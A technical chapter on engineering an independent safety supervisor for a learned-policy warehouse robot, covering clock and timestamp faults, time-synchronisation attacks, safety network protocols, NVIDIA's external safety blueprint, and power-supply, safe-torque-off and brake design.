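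The fault was in the timestamps attached to the images, so a perfect clock would not have prevented it. On the warehouse robot, if each image carried the next image's timestamp, every image would look 33 ms newer than it was. At full speed that is an error of 5 cm, and it would last until someone restarted the software. The camera should write the timestamp into the image so that software cannot later pair an image with the wrong one.

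### Monotonic clocks and sequence counters

A program that only needs to measure elapsed time should use the operating system's monotonic clock, which typically counts from startup and never steps back, rather than the time of day. On Linux, time synchronisation can still adjust this clock's rate, usually by no more than 0.05 per cent, or 0.05 ms in a 100 ms timeout. The clock also depends on the oscillator, so if the oscillator runs at half its normal frequency, an image 180 ms old appears to be 90 ms old.

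Monotonic clocks on two computers start at different points, so a receiver cannot find a message's age by subtracting the sender's timestamp from its own clock reading. It can measure the time since the message arrived, but this leaves out any delay on the way. A sequence counter helps with part of the problem. The camera numbers its images, and the receiver rejects any number it has already seen, which catches a frozen image unless the camera driver renumbers it. The receiver can also detect a growing delay by comparing the count with its own clock. If the delay grew from 22 to 180 ms, as in Negri's crowded warehouse, the count would fall almost five images behind.

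This comparison works only over short periods. Two ordinary crystals might differ by 50 parts per million, which adds up to 4.3 s, or about 130 images, in a day. A delay that built up over many hours would look the same as this drift. The count also would not show a delay present from the start.

The watchdog can measure an image's age on its own oscillator if it triggers the camera. It starts a timer with each trigger, the camera writes the trigger's number into the image, and the supervisor returns that number with its permission. The time between trigger and permission is the image's age. This needs an extra wire and a camera with a trigger input. If the wire breaks, no images arrive and the robot stops.

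A 32-bit millisecond counter returns to zero after 49.7 days. A program that subtracts two readings in 32-bit arithmetic still gets the right interval, but one that checks whether the current reading exceeds a stored deadline may wait for weeks.

Some faults depend on how long a system has been running. AVweb's *FAA Mandates 787 Electrical Reboots* reports that a software overflow made the Boeing 787's generator control units fail after 248 days of continuous power, possibly causing the loss of all AC power. A likely cause is a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 248.6 days. Having several units did not protect against an overflow that could occur in all of them.

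The second fault affected a check on message age. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), an order from the US aviation regulator, the 787 might lose its monitoring for stale data after 51 days of continuous power. The network carries airspeed, altitude and attitude, among other data, according to an FAA notice to other countries' authorities (2020). If a network switch also failed and the data went stale, the aircraft might use it without warning. The regulator ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals. A warehouse operator could do the same, preferably restarting the policy's computer and the supervisor's on different days.

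### Network time as a common cause

Computers that need the same time of day usually get it over a network. The Network Time Protocol (NTP) is the most widely known method, and industrial networks use the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) for greater accuracy. A computer exchanges messages with a time source and measures the round trip. As *Resilience Bounds of Network Clock Synchronization with Fault Correction* (2020) explains, both protocols take the one-way delay to be half of the round trip. If the real delays are d₁ on the way out and d₂ on the way back, the clock ends up wrong by

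error = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

If a message takes 90 ms to go out and the reply takes 10 ms to come back, the clock error is 40 ms. Practical programs reduce this error by averaging or by preferring fast exchanges, but they cannot remove the part caused by a lasting difference in delay between the two directions.

A false source can do more damage. *A Security Analysis and Revised Security Extension for the Precision Time Protocol* (2016) describes an experiment in which a computer received false PTP messages with times 800 ms ahead, and its clock settled at an average of 400 ms ahead. Deployment mistakes can have a similar effect, because the computer cannot verify that a time message is legitimate. Tying each clock's identity to its network address blocked this attack, but it would not help against a legitimate source that sends the wrong time.

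Cryptographic signatures do not fully solve the problem either. *SoK* (2025), a survey on the trustworthiness of digital clocks, notes that one method of authenticating NTP broadcasts works only if the devices already roughly agree on the time. It also describes an attack that keeps a computer's clock stuck at one moment. This would be especially dangerous for a supervisor, because the age it calculates for its last image would stop growing.

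A supervisor with its own computer still shares a clock with the policy if both computers follow the same time source. *Vulnerability Analysis of Time Synchronization in Automotive Ethernet* (2022) examines in-car networks in which all the other nodes set their clocks by a master. In a robot with the same arrangement, if the master clock jumps, the policy's and the supervisor's clocks jump together, so comparing them does not reveal the jump.

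An error that every device shares cancels out when a computer subtracts timestamps to find a message's age. The age becomes wrong if the master clock jumps and one device does not follow. Suppose the master steps back by two seconds while the laser scanner keeps its own time. Distances measured two seconds ago would then look fresh to both computers. The policy might combine them with a new image and steer towards a person, and the supervisor would accept the same old distances and grant permission. The wrong time would raise q, the share of dangerous policy failures that also disable the supervisor, even though the two computers share no processor or oscillator.

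*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines, warns that attacks on clock synchronisation can cascade into control failures across several devices. Documented cases of such attacks on warehouse robots are hard to find. False time stamps disrupted Ingenuity's control, but the fault did not come from a shared time source.

### Which checks need a common time

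Separate clocks make it harder to combine sensors or compare two channels. A camera and a laser scanner, for example, can confirm each other's detection of a moving person only if both observations come from nearly the same moment. But most of the checks that stop the robot don't need observations matched in time.

| Check | Time it needs |
|---|---|
| Has a heartbeat arrived within 100 ms? | Elapsed time on the watchdog |
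| Is it time to trigger safe torque off after braking? | Elapsed time on the drive |
| Is this a new image? | None, only a sequence counter |
| How old is the image behind this permission? | Elapsed time if the watchdog triggers the camera, otherwise a common time |
| Does either sensor report an obstacle within the braking distance? | Elapsed time, to check that each sensor's data is fresh |
| Do both sensors place the same person in the same spot? | Common time |
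| Do both channels measure the same speed at the same moment? | Common time |

Even the last two need only modest accuracy. If a person and the robot approach each other at a combined 3 m/s, a clock difference of 10 ms shifts the person's apparent position by 3 cm. Two crystals that differ by 50 parts per million take more than three minutes to drift 10 ms apart.

The supervisor can therefore run on its own oscillator and accept small corrections from the network. It should apply them gradually and reject any that are too large for drift to explain. The two crystals can drift apart by about 3 ms in one minute, so a two-second correction after a minute of normal running points to a fault. The supervisor can then stop comparing positions and slow the robot down, while continuing the checks based on elapsed time.

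A false source that drifts slowly enough will pass this test. At 50 parts per million, it could accumulate 100 ms of error in about 33 minutes. The limit on image age, which determines whether the robot may move at all, should therefore depend on the watchdog's own timer even when a common time is available.

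## Sharing a network

A supervisor with its own processor and timer still has to send messages to the motors, often over links that also carry the policy's camera images and speed commands. The warehouse robot has three such links: a fast bus to the drives, an internal Ethernet between its computers and sensors, and a wireless link to a remote stop button or a supervisor elsewhere in the building.

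### How a stop message gets delayed

The bus to the drives is often EtherCAT, an industrial form of Ethernet. One computer sends a frame that passes through every drive in turn, and each drive reads its own commands as the frame goes by. Other programs cannot congest this bus, because only that computer starts frames. But if that computer is the module that also runs the policy, and the policy keeps the processor busy, the frame leaves late and delays any stop command in it. A broken cable cuts off every drive beyond the break, unless the wiring forms a ring.

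EtherCAT devices have an ordinary watchdog for such gaps. Beckhoff's *General notes for setting the watchdog* gives a default of 100 ms, in which the warehouse robot travels 15 cm. Another watchdog checks that a device's processor is still communicating with its network chip, because the chip may keep forwarding frames after the processor has crashed.

Messages on the internal Ethernet queue at a switch. Suppose the supervisor's board sends its stop messages through a switch port that runs at 100 Mbit/s, and 1 MB of camera images is already waiting there. The stop message waits 80 ms, during which the robot travels 12 cm, and if the queue is full the switch discards the message. The images may be sent to that port even if no device there needs them, because ROS 2 programs can address data to a group of receivers, and a simple switch copies such data to all its ports.

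Better switches send urgent messages first, so a stop message waits only for the frame already being sent, about 0.12 ms at this speed. The switch should assign urgency by the port a message arrives on, because a faulty policy program could mark its own traffic as urgent.

A failed switch can cut off the supervisor while the policy keeps driving the robot. This happens if the policy's module has a direct cable to the motor bus but the supervisor's board reaches the bus through the switch. The robot then stops only if it needs a continuous permission signal from the supervisor to move.

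Radio is the least predictable link. Steel racks block it, other devices use the same frequencies, and a moving robot has to switch between access points. Robots that stream video for their policies take up capacity on the same channel. A remote stop button should therefore use run-on-permission and transmit a signal until someone presses it. The robot runs only while it receives the signal, so it also stops if the button's battery runs out or the robot drives out of range.

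### The black channel

Industrial safety protocols treat the whole network as a black channel, meaning that nobody relies on it for safety. The devices at the two ends check every message themselves. This avoids having to certify every switch and radio in the network, which would be expensive, and replacing one might mean starting again. IEC 61784-3 is the international standard for such protocols.

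One of them is Fail Safe over EtherCAT (FSoE). EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019) describes how a master, such as a safety controller, exchanges frames with a slave, such as a drive. If the supervisor's board were the master, one exchange would work as follows.

1. The supervisor's board puts its permission into a small safety frame, sends it and starts a watchdog.
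2. The frame travels to the drive inside ordinary EtherCAT data.
3. The drive checks the frame. If it is valid, the drive restarts its own watchdog and replies with a safety frame, which might contain its speed.
4. The board checks the reply and only then creates the next frame.
5. If either watchdog expires, that device goes into a state called Reset and puts its outputs into their safe state. For the drive, this could mean STO.

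After a reset, the two devices have to set up their connection again before the drive can leave its safe state. The table shows how the devices detect the main kinds of error.

| Error | Example | Detected by |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A cable breaks | Watchdog |
| Delay | The frame waits behind camera images | Watchdog |
| Repetition | A switch sends an old permission again | Sequence number |
| Wrong order | A permission arrives after a later stop | Sequence number |
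| Corruption | Electrical interference flips a bit | Checksum |
| Wrong address | The drive receives another drive's permission | Connection number |

Both devices keep track of the sequence number and include it in the checksum calculation instead of sending it in the frame. An old frame therefore fails the check even if every bit in it is intact.

The policy's computer can carry these frames. ICube Robotics, a research group that publishes an EtherCAT driver for ROS 2, explains that the driver needs no safety certification because it is part of the black channel and only copies the safety data. If Linux crashes, the frames stop and the drives enter their safe state. But the policy's computer should not create the frames. A typical FSoE device runs the safety protocol on two redundant controllers, and a master running as a Linux program beside the policy would again depend on everything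 the two programs share.

The EtherCAT Technology Group puts FSoE's probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour, or less than one failure in 100,000 years. This is 1 per cent of the highest rate that IEC 61508 allows for the whole safety function at the level FSoE targets. The figure assumes a very bad network, on which one bit in a hundred arrives wrong. Nearly four in ten of even the shortest, 48-bit frames would then arrive damaged, so the robot would be safe but would hardly ever move.

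FSoE can detect that a stop message is missing but cannot deliver it, so each drive must be able to brake and reach the safe state without the network. The protocol also cannot detect whether the supervisor gave a permission by mistake.

### Choosing a timeout

A single lost frame does not have to stop the robot. EtherCAT sends data in fixed cycles and repeats the same safety frame each cycle until a new one replaces it, so the next cycle can deliver the lost frame if the watchdog has not expired. On a wired bus, this adds almost no delay. EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT (FSoE)* mentions robots that use the protocol in an 8 kHz control loop, where three cycles take less than 0.4 ms.

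Over radio, the designer has to weigh a slower reaction against needless stops. Suppose a supervisor sends r permissions a second, each gets lost with probability p regardless of the others, and the robot stops after k losses in a row. The average time between needless stops is

T = (1 − pᵏ) / [r · (1 − p) · pᵏ]

The table assumes 50 messages a second, with 1 per cent of them lost. Its second and third columns are measured from the last permission that arrived.

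| Losses before a stop | Time without permission | Distance at 1.5 m/s | Average time between needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 3 cm | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 40 ms | 6 cm | 3.4 minutes |
| 3 | 60 ms | 9 cm | 5.6 hours |
| 4 | 80 ms | 12 cm | 23 days |
| 5 | 100 ms | 15 cm | 6.4 years |

With a limit of three, one robot stops needlessly once or twice in a shift, which its operators might accept. In a fleet of 50, however, a robot stops needlessly about every seven minutes. Raising the limit to four adds 3 cm of travel and reduces this to about two stops a day for the whole fleet. Requiring a reply makes needless stops more frequent. If the permission and the reply each have a 1 per cent chance of being lost, a limit of three gives a needless stop every 43 minutes per robot.

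These figures depend heavily on losses being independent, but radio losses tend to come in bursts. Suppose the average loss is still 1 per cent, but after one loss the next message has a 50 per cent chance of being lost too. Three losses in a row then occur about every 16 seconds. To bring that interval back to at least 5.6 hours, the robot would have to tolerate 14 losses in a row, or 280 ms and 42 cm.

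If the 1 per cent consists of two-second outages while the robot changes access points, one occurs every 200 seconds on average, and each lasts longer than any reasonable timeout. The average loss rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a timeout. The designer should first work out the longest timeout that the stopping distance allows, then record the lengths of the gaps on the robot's real routes. If too many gaps exceed the timeout, the warehouse needs better radio coverage or the robots must drive more slowly.

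### NVIDIA's supervisor in the building

A supervisor outside the robot can use cameras that show what is around a corner from the robot. Mint describes controllers from Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company, that combine information from several sources so that a humanoid robot can locate a person. Any information that comes from outside the robot has to be trustworthy.

NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint is reference software for this kind of supervision. A neural network detects people and vehicles in images from the building's cameras and turns their movements into events, such as a person entering an area. A second program combines events from several cameras, and a decision program sends commands to the robot.

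The main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, its own sensors can wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the decision program temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard protection if the forklift is in the trailer, no people are in the trailer, and nobody is in a restricted area near its gate. If any of these conditions fails, the program sends a command to unmute the protection.

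Unlike the signal from a remote stop button, the message from outside switches protection off, so without the network the forklift is safe only while its protection is on.

The blueprint also marks old events as stale. NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration* gives a default limit of 1,000 ms for the program that combines events. Rejecting old data is right for a permission but risky for a warning. The decision program counts the people who cross the trailer's entrance, so if it ignored a late report of someone going in, its count could stay at zero. A late warning should make the program unmute, even if it is too old to show where the person is now.

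Another monitor checks the condition of the perception software and has a similar weakness. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* explain that when this monitor reports a fault, the decision program logs new events but does not act on them, which suppresses decisions "rather than commanding a safe state". If the fault occurs while the forklift's protection is off, the program may therefore fail to act on a report that a person has entered. NVIDIA labels the monitor a preview, has not validated this behaviour for safety use, and lets users leave the monitor out.

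### Losing the link while protection is muted

Suppose the radio link fails while the forklift is in the trailer with its protection muted, and a worker then walks in behind it. The cameras detect the worker and the decision program sends the command to unmute, but the forklift never receives it.

According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, the decision program in the building logs a warning if no acknowledgement arrives within 3 s. If sending fails outright, it logs an error and does not automatically retry. For a forklift controller that does not respond, the guide says "external safety measures required".

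A receiver program at the forklift's end counts missed heartbeats. It counts the first miss after 5 s and another every 5.5 s. By default, it raises a fault at the tenth miss, after 54.5 s. The guide's sample commands set the limit to 100 misses, so the fault comes after about nine minutes. NVIDIA says to use that limit only for demonstrations over a noisy link and to keep the default in production.

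Even the default is far too slow to protect the worker. At 1.5 m/s, a forklift could back out of a 15 m trailer in 10 s and drive through the warehouse for another 44 s with its protection still off.

The receiver program only simulates the forklift's side, so what a real forklift does after the fault depends on the company that installs the system. In the blueprint's other example, which monitors the distance between people and a humanoid robot, the receiver keeps its last decision when no command arrives. If that decision was normal operation, the receiver stays in normal operation after the link is lost, until the heartbeat limit is reached.

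The blueprint handles faults inside the building better. If the decision program loses contact with the software that supplies its events, it locks into a safe state and keeps sending the command to unmute. This lockout works only if the link to the forklift is intact. It can also be slow to start, because the supplying software sends a heartbeat every 2 s and the default limit in the guide's humanoid example is ten missed heartbeats.

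To be safe when the link fails, the forklift has to end the muting itself. Its own safety controller should switch the protection back on unless a new mute command arrives before the last one expires. The forklift may then get stuck in the trailer because its sensors detect the walls as obstacles, which gives operators a reason to want a longer timeout.

A rough calculation shows how short the timeout has to be. Suppose a worker enters the monitored area 6 m from the forklift, and the two approach each other at a combined 3 m/s. The last mute command may be based on events from a second earlier, in which time they close 3 m. Braking at 2 m/s² takes another 1.7 m, including the distance the worker walks while the forklift brakes. The remaining 1.3 m leaves about 0.4 s for the timeout and the onboard protection's reaction combined.

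A heartbeat every 5 s is too infrequent to support such a timeout, however few misses the receiver tolerates. Fifty messages a second could support it, and with the blueprint's 64-byte packets they would total only about 3 kB. Under the bursty losses described above, a timeout of 0.3 s would switch the protection back on needlessly about once every 18 hours.

The packets have most of what a black-channel protocol needs, including a sequence number, a time stamp and a checksum. But the time stamp stays at zero when the decision program runs on the chip's safety island, a part with its own processor for safety functions. NVIDIA says this does not affect the decision, but it means a receiver cannot use the time stamp to reject an old command.

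Recovery after a fault is another weak point. NVIDIA tells operators to confirm that nobody is in the trailer before they release the lockout. But when the receiver restarts, it requests the release automatically, and the decision program grants it if the fault has cleared. The decision program then resets its internal state. If this resets the count of people, the count will omit any worker still in the trailer, and the program might later mute the forklift's protection while that worker is inside.

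The blueprint is still an early-access release, and NVIDIA added the lockout only in version 1.3. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, inspected the safety concept of the trailer example. A finished product may well handle a lost link better than these reference programs, but an engineer should test it by cutting the link while the protection is muted.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

A remote service can also be a common cause for a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless cars got stuck at intersections. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests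 came in that the answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

The power cut made Waymo's cars need more help and slowed that help down at the same time. Waymo did not report a lost link, and no timeout or checksum would have prevented the problem. The company could have reduced it with spare staff or with cars that needed fewer confirmations.

The cause is less clear in a later case in China. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped one evening. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and gave no details, so the case is not evidence that a network failed. Nobody was hurt, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road.

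Standing still in that lane is a poor safe state for a car. A vehicle that depends on a remote service needs to be able to reach a better place to stop without it. Standing still is a better safe state for the warehouse robot, although a whole fleet that stops at once could block an emergency exit.

### A stop wire, a second network or a safety protocol

A designer can send the stop signal over a dedicated wire, over a dedicated second network, or over the policy's network using a safety protocol. In the table, the robot needs continuous permission to move and the second network has its own switch.

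| | Stop wire | Second network | Safety protocol on the shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy floods its own network | No effect | No effect | The robot may stop needlessly |
| The policy's switch fails | No effect | No effect | The robot stops |
| The stop signal's own cable breaks | The robot stops | The robot stops | The robot stops |
| A message arrives corrupted | Does not apply | Needs a safety protocol too | The receiver rejects it |
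| Can it carry a speed limit? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it reach a moving robot from the building? | No | By radio | By radio |

A stop wire needs no timeout for lost messages. Its main weakness is that a short circuit to a live wire could keep the permission switched on. Safety controllers commonly guard against this with two wires and brief test pulses.

A second network mainly improves availability. If two radio links each lose 1 per cent of messages independently, and the robot needs only one copy of each message, it loses one message in 10,000. It could then stop after two losses in a row and still make only one needless stop in 23 days. But a steel trailer may well block both radios at once, even if they use different frequencies.

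For the warehouse robot, the best choice is probably a stop wire from the supervisor's board to the drives' STO inputs. A safety protocol on the shared network can add speed limits and a controlled braking ramp, and the wire still works if the protocol fails. Radio can carry the remote stop button and the building's warnings. A radio signal should switch off onboard protection only if the robot automatically restores it within a fraction of a second of losing the link.

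## Sharing a power supply

A stop wire uses a voltage to signal that the robot may move. On the warehouse robot, that voltage comes from the same battery that powers the wheels and the arm. So even a supervisor with its own board, clock and wire to the drives depends on a battery that the policy's commands can overload.

### From a wrong command to a restart

A battery behaves roughly like a fixed voltage V₀ behind a small resistance R. When the robot draws a current I, the voltage left for all its devices is

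V = V₀ − I · R

Suppose the battery supplies 48 V, and its cells, connectors and cables have a combined resistance of 0.05 Ω. In normal driving the robot draws 20 A, which lowers the voltage to 47 V. Then the policy misjudges a scene and commands the base to accelerate as hard as it can while the arm reverses its swing.

1. The wheels and all the joints demand high torque at once, and their drives draw 200 A.
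2. The voltage drops by 10 V, to 38 V.
3. The converters, which turn the battery's voltage into the lower voltages that computers need, cut out below 40 V. The policy's module and the supervisor's board each have one, and both converters stop.
4. The capacitors at the computers' inputs run down within milliseconds, and both computers lose the contents of their working memory.
5. Without commands or permission, the drives stop drawing current. The voltage recovers, the converters switch on again and both computers restart.

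Engineers call such a voltage dip a brownout. It raises q, the share of dangerous policy failures that also disable the supervisor, because the commands that draw the most current are often the ones that move the robot most violently. If the policy attempts the same movement after the restart, the sequence repeats.

Large voltage dips can occur without an error. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23.5 kg robot bicycle controlled by learned policies. When it jumps onto a table 1 m high, it draws up to 4.5 kW, and its battery voltage, at most 58.8 V, sags by up to 20 V. If the battery was full, these figures imply a current of about 116 A and a resistance of 0.17 Ω, more than three times the value assumed for the warehouse robot. Smaller robots have the problem too. *Mining Energy-Related Practices in Robotics Software* (2021) quotes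 a developer who warned that "the current peaks can bring the robot down".

The margin shrinks as the battery discharges, because V₀ falls. Cold and age also shrink it by increasing R. With a fresh battery, the warehouse robot reaches the 40 V cut-off at 160 A. If V₀ has fallen to 44 V and R has risen to 0.08 Ω, it reaches the cut-off at 50 A.

The voltage also varies from one part of the robot to another. *Rhoban Football Club* (2019), a paper from a robot football team, reports that the voltage dropped by up to 4 V between the first and last of six motors wired in series along a leg. With a three-cell battery, that left only about 8 V at the ankle. A voltmeter at the battery would not have detected this drop, so the supervisor's board should measure the voltage at its own input.

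### Short circuits, disconnection, overvoltage and ground faults

The cables in a robot arm bend with every movement, which can wear through their insulation. If the supply and return wires touch with a contact resistance of 0.01 Ω, about 800 A flows and the voltage drops to 8 V for everything the battery powers. A fuse ends the short circuit by melting, but even if that takes only 10 ms, the computers' input capacitors may not be able to keep them running that long.

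Lithium batteries also have a battery management system, which disconnects the cells if the current, voltage or temperature leaves a safe range, regardless of what the robot is doing. The one on the robot bicycle originally allowed 4,640 W for 23 ms, only slightly more than the peak power of a table jump. Bokser and colleagues changed its settings to allow 7,356 W for 80 ms, which shortened the battery life. If such a system disconnects the battery, the policy and the supervisor lose power together, however good their converters are.

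Braking can instead raise the supply voltage. A braking motor acts as a generator and returns energy to the battery, but if the battery is disconnected, the energy charges the capacitors on the supply lines. Suppose the warehouse robot weighs 200 kg and is moving at 1.5 m/s, which gives it 225 J of kinetic energy. If a tenth of that reaches capacitors totalling 0.01 F, their voltage rises from 48 to 82 V, which can destroy electronics built for a 48 V battery. Bokser and colleagues measured a voltage spike when their robot bicycle landed and its motors briefly acted as generators. They fitted a circuit that clamps such spikes.

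Overvoltage is more dangerous than a brownout because it can cause lasting damage, such as a permission output that is stuck on.

If the motors and the supervisor share a return wire with a resistance of 0.01 Ω, a current of 200 A shifts the supervisor's ground, the level it measures voltages from, by 2 V. When the supervisor outputs 0 V to forbid motion, the drive may then receive 2 V, which a 3.3 V logic input could read as permission. Industrial drives use 24 V signals, which leave a much larger margin.

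### While the computers restart

During a brownout, the drives may keep working after the voltage has dropped too low for the computers' power converters. Then, as when the module hangs, a stop-on-command robot may keep driving, but a run-on-permission robot stops.

The riskiest moment is when the voltage returns. The drives may be ready within a second, the supervisor's board a little later, and the policy's module after 20 seconds. Until the supervisor's program starts, no software controls the board's output pins, so the voltage on each pin depends on the circuit around it.

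According to its manual, NI's roboRIO 2.0, a controller for competition robots, disables its motor outputs below 7 V by default, while the processor and most communications keep running. This removes the load that probably caused the dip. The controller loses its state only below 4.5 V. It reboots once the voltage has recovered to 4.65 V, but the motor outputs stay off until the voltage is above 7 V. If the controller did not reboot, it turns the outputs back on only at 7.85 V, which prevents them from switching on and off around a single limit.

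According to the manual, the controller disconnects its general-purpose output pins during a brownout and while starting up, and resistors then pull these pins up towards 3.3 V. If a designer used a high voltage on one of these pins as the permission signal, the robot would receive permission while no program was in control. NI notes that a resistor of lower value can pull a pin down instead. With the controller's 40 kΩ resistors, a 4 kΩ resistor to ground would hold the pin at 0.3 V.

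The drives also need the right settings. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* warns that a drive may enable its motor automatically after a power outage, and recommends disabling this feature if it creates a hazard. Kollmorgen's *STO (Safe Torque Off)* describes a drive with two restart modes. By default, after STO interrupts a running motor, the controller must disable the motor, clear the fault and re-enable the motor. In the other mode, the motor regains torque as soon as the STO inputs return to 24 V. If the drive stayed on through a brownout in this second mode, the returning permission voltage would act as a start command.

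The warehouse robot's permission should therefore be off by default at every stage. The resistor keeps the pin low until the supervisor's program starts, and the external watchdog also starts with permission off. The supervisor then checks its sensors and its own power supply, and turns permission on only after a person has released the robot.

### Two-channel safe torque off

A typical robot motor turns because six transistors in its drive switch current through the windings in a rotating pattern. A circuit called a gate driver controls each transistor. STO disables the gate drivers. The battery voltage remains at the transistors, but without the switching pattern it cannot keep the motor turning.

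Texas Instruments' *TUEV-Assessed Safe Torque Off (STO) Reference Design for Industrial Drives (IEC 61800-5-2)* uses two channels, each of which has its own 24 V input and cuts a different supply.

- The first channel cuts the 3.3 V supply to the input side of the gate drivers, which receives the switching pattern.
- The second cuts the 24 V supply to a converter that powers the output side, which controls the transistors.

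The motor can run only while both inputs are on. Each input counts as off below 10 V and on above 15 V, so a ground shift of 2 V doesn't switch it on or off. If a switch in one channel sticks on, the other channel can still remove the torque.

A stuck switch has no visible effect until the second one fails too, so the drive has to test for it. The external safety controller briefly switches each input off for up to 1 ms, and a filter keeps these pulses from stopping the motor. If a microcontroller in the drive detects no pulse for more than 4 ms, it disables both channels. The microcontroller also opens each of the two supply switches for 200 microseconds at a time, too briefly for the gate drivers to lose power, and measures the result. Kollmorgen's drive also compares its two inputs. If only one switches off, the motor loses its torque within 10 ms, and the drive reports a fault if the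 inputs still differ after 100 ms.

The two channels can still fail together because of a fault in their power supply. Texas Instruments allows a single 3.3 V supply for both channels only if it has two independent protection circuits, so that one failed circuit cannot expose both channels to overvoltage. The certification company TÜV SÜD assessed the design as generally suitable for SIL 3, the second-highest of four safety levels in IEC 61508. The drive's manufacturer still has to estimate β, the fraction of failures with a common cause, and check the circuit board for faults that would affect both channels.

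Both channels can also fail together at the cable, because their wires often run side by side. According to Schneider Electric, STO stops working if a damaged cable connects both wires to an outside voltage. Unless an upstream device detects such faults, for example with test pulses, the company requires a protected cable and recommends a grounded shield.

Since STO does not brake, the warehouse robot would coast for 5.6 m from full speed if friction slowed it at only 0.2 m/s². STO also leaves dangerous voltages in the drive, so a technician still has to disconnect the power before touching the electronics.

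In rare cases, a motor can move after STO has acted. *Safe torque off function*, a page from an ABB drive manual, warns that if several power transistors fail at once, a permanent-magnet motor can turn by up to 180/p degrees, where p is its number of pole pairs. A motor with four pole pairs could therefore turn by up to 45 degrees. Behind a 50:1 gearbox, that would move the joint by 0.9 degrees and the tip of a 1 m arm by about 1.6 cm, enough to pinch a finger.

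### Spring-applied brakes

A spring-applied brake is the usual way to hold a load without power. A spring presses a friction disc against a plate, and an electromagnet pulls them apart while current flows, so the shaft can turn only while the brake has power. When the power fails, the magnet releases and the spring stops the shaft.

STO removes the torque immediately, but the brake takes time to engage, as Schneider Electric points out. A freely falling load would drop 1.2 cm if the brake took 50 ms to engage, and 4.9 cm if it took 100 ms. During a planned stop, the drive can prevent this drop by holding the load until the brake has engaged. Synapticon's *Safe Torque Off (STO) and Safe Brake Control (SBC)* describes a drive function that engages the brake, by cutting the brake's supply, before the drive loses power. In a sudden power failure, the drive may have too little energy left to hold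 the load while the brake closes.

Many of these brakes are holding brakes, which keep a stationary joint in place but wear quickly if they regularly have to stop a moving one. The warehouse robot's wheels would need a brake that can absorb the energy of repeated stops from full speed without stopping the robot so abruptly that it tips over or drops its load.

Wear is also a danger on vertical axes. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's accident insurers, notes that the motor's brake is usually the only thing holding such an axis at standstill, and warns of mechanical wear and dirt. Schneider Electric tells users to fit a certified external brake rather than rely on the internal holding brake as a safety measure.

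Robot arms vary in which joints have brakes. Techman Robot's safety manual describes a brake on each joint that locks automatically in an emergency stop to prevent "unlimited sagging". Some small arms have brakes on only the first three joints, so the wrist is free to move when the power fails and the gripper may slowly sink. Even an engaged brake may be designed to slip under enough force. Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* describes a friction clutch in each joint brake that lets a person move the unpowered arm in an emergency by pushing or pulling hard.

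A brake can also fail to engage. Universal Robots' *Safe Brake System* describes a check that the brakes have engaged before the arm switches off its motors. If they have not, the arm keeps the motors powered and stands still until an operator shuts it down in a controlled way. This keeps the arm from falling, but if the power fails while the brakes are faulty, nothing holds the arm up. Engineers should therefore test the brakes regularly, even on an arm that checks them before each shutdown.

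### Rails, converters and sources

Suppliers may call a supervisor "separately powered" when only its rail (a supply line at a particular voltage) is separate. That rail may share a converter with the policy's rail, and even separate converters may draw on the same battery. Only a separate source, such as a second battery or a charged capacitor, can power the supervisor when the main battery cannot. Each arrangement in the table is assumed to have one fuse or current limit for the supervisor and another for the policy's hardware.

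| Event | Own rail, shared converter | Own converter, shared battery | Own source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor on the policy's rail has a short circuit | Should survive | Survives | Survives |
| The policy's converter fails | Stops | Survives | Survives |
| The battery voltage sags | Stops below the converter's limit | Stops below the converter's limit | Survives |
| The battery disconnects | Stops | Stops | Survives |
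| Braking raises the battery voltage | Possible damage | Possible damage | Survives if isolated |

Duplicate power components may not give a robot independent power supplies. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes a small humanoid whose motors draw power through two converters fed by a single battery. The rescue robot in *Athena* (2026) has two battery boxes, and a distribution board automatically switches between them, or to an external supply, to keep the robot running when one box is empty. The motors and computers still share the board and whichever source is active. A separate emergency-stop board lets an operator cut power to the motors without switching off the computers.

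### Building a separately powered safety channel

For the warehouse robot, a designer could proceed as follows.

1. **Branch off at the battery.** The supervisor's supply wires start at the battery terminals, ahead of the cables to the motors. The voltage that the motors' current loses in those cables then does not affect the supervisor.
2. **Fit separate fuses.** The supervisor and each motor have their own. The designer selects them so that a short circuit in the arm melts the arm's fuse before it melts the battery's main fuse.
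3. **Add an isolated converter.** It produces 24 V for the supervisor and passes energy through a transformer, with no wire between the two sides. Ground shifts therefore stay on the motors' side.
4. **Isolate the signals too.** A USB cable between the policy's computer and the supervisor's board would connect their grounds again. Optical or digital isolators can carry the signals without a direct electrical connection.
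5. **Store some energy behind a diode.** The diode lets current flow from the converter into a capacitor but not back, so the capacitor can supply only the supervisor and not a short circuit elsewhere.
6. **Monitor the supervisor's voltage in hardware.** If it becomes too high or too low, a circuit withdraws permission without waiting for a program. The drives' permission signal comes from this supply, so it also disappears if the supply fails completely.
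7. **Monitor the battery voltage.** If it stays below 42 V for more than a few milliseconds, the supervisor withdraws permission. The drives can then start to brake before the policy's computer cuts out at 40 V.

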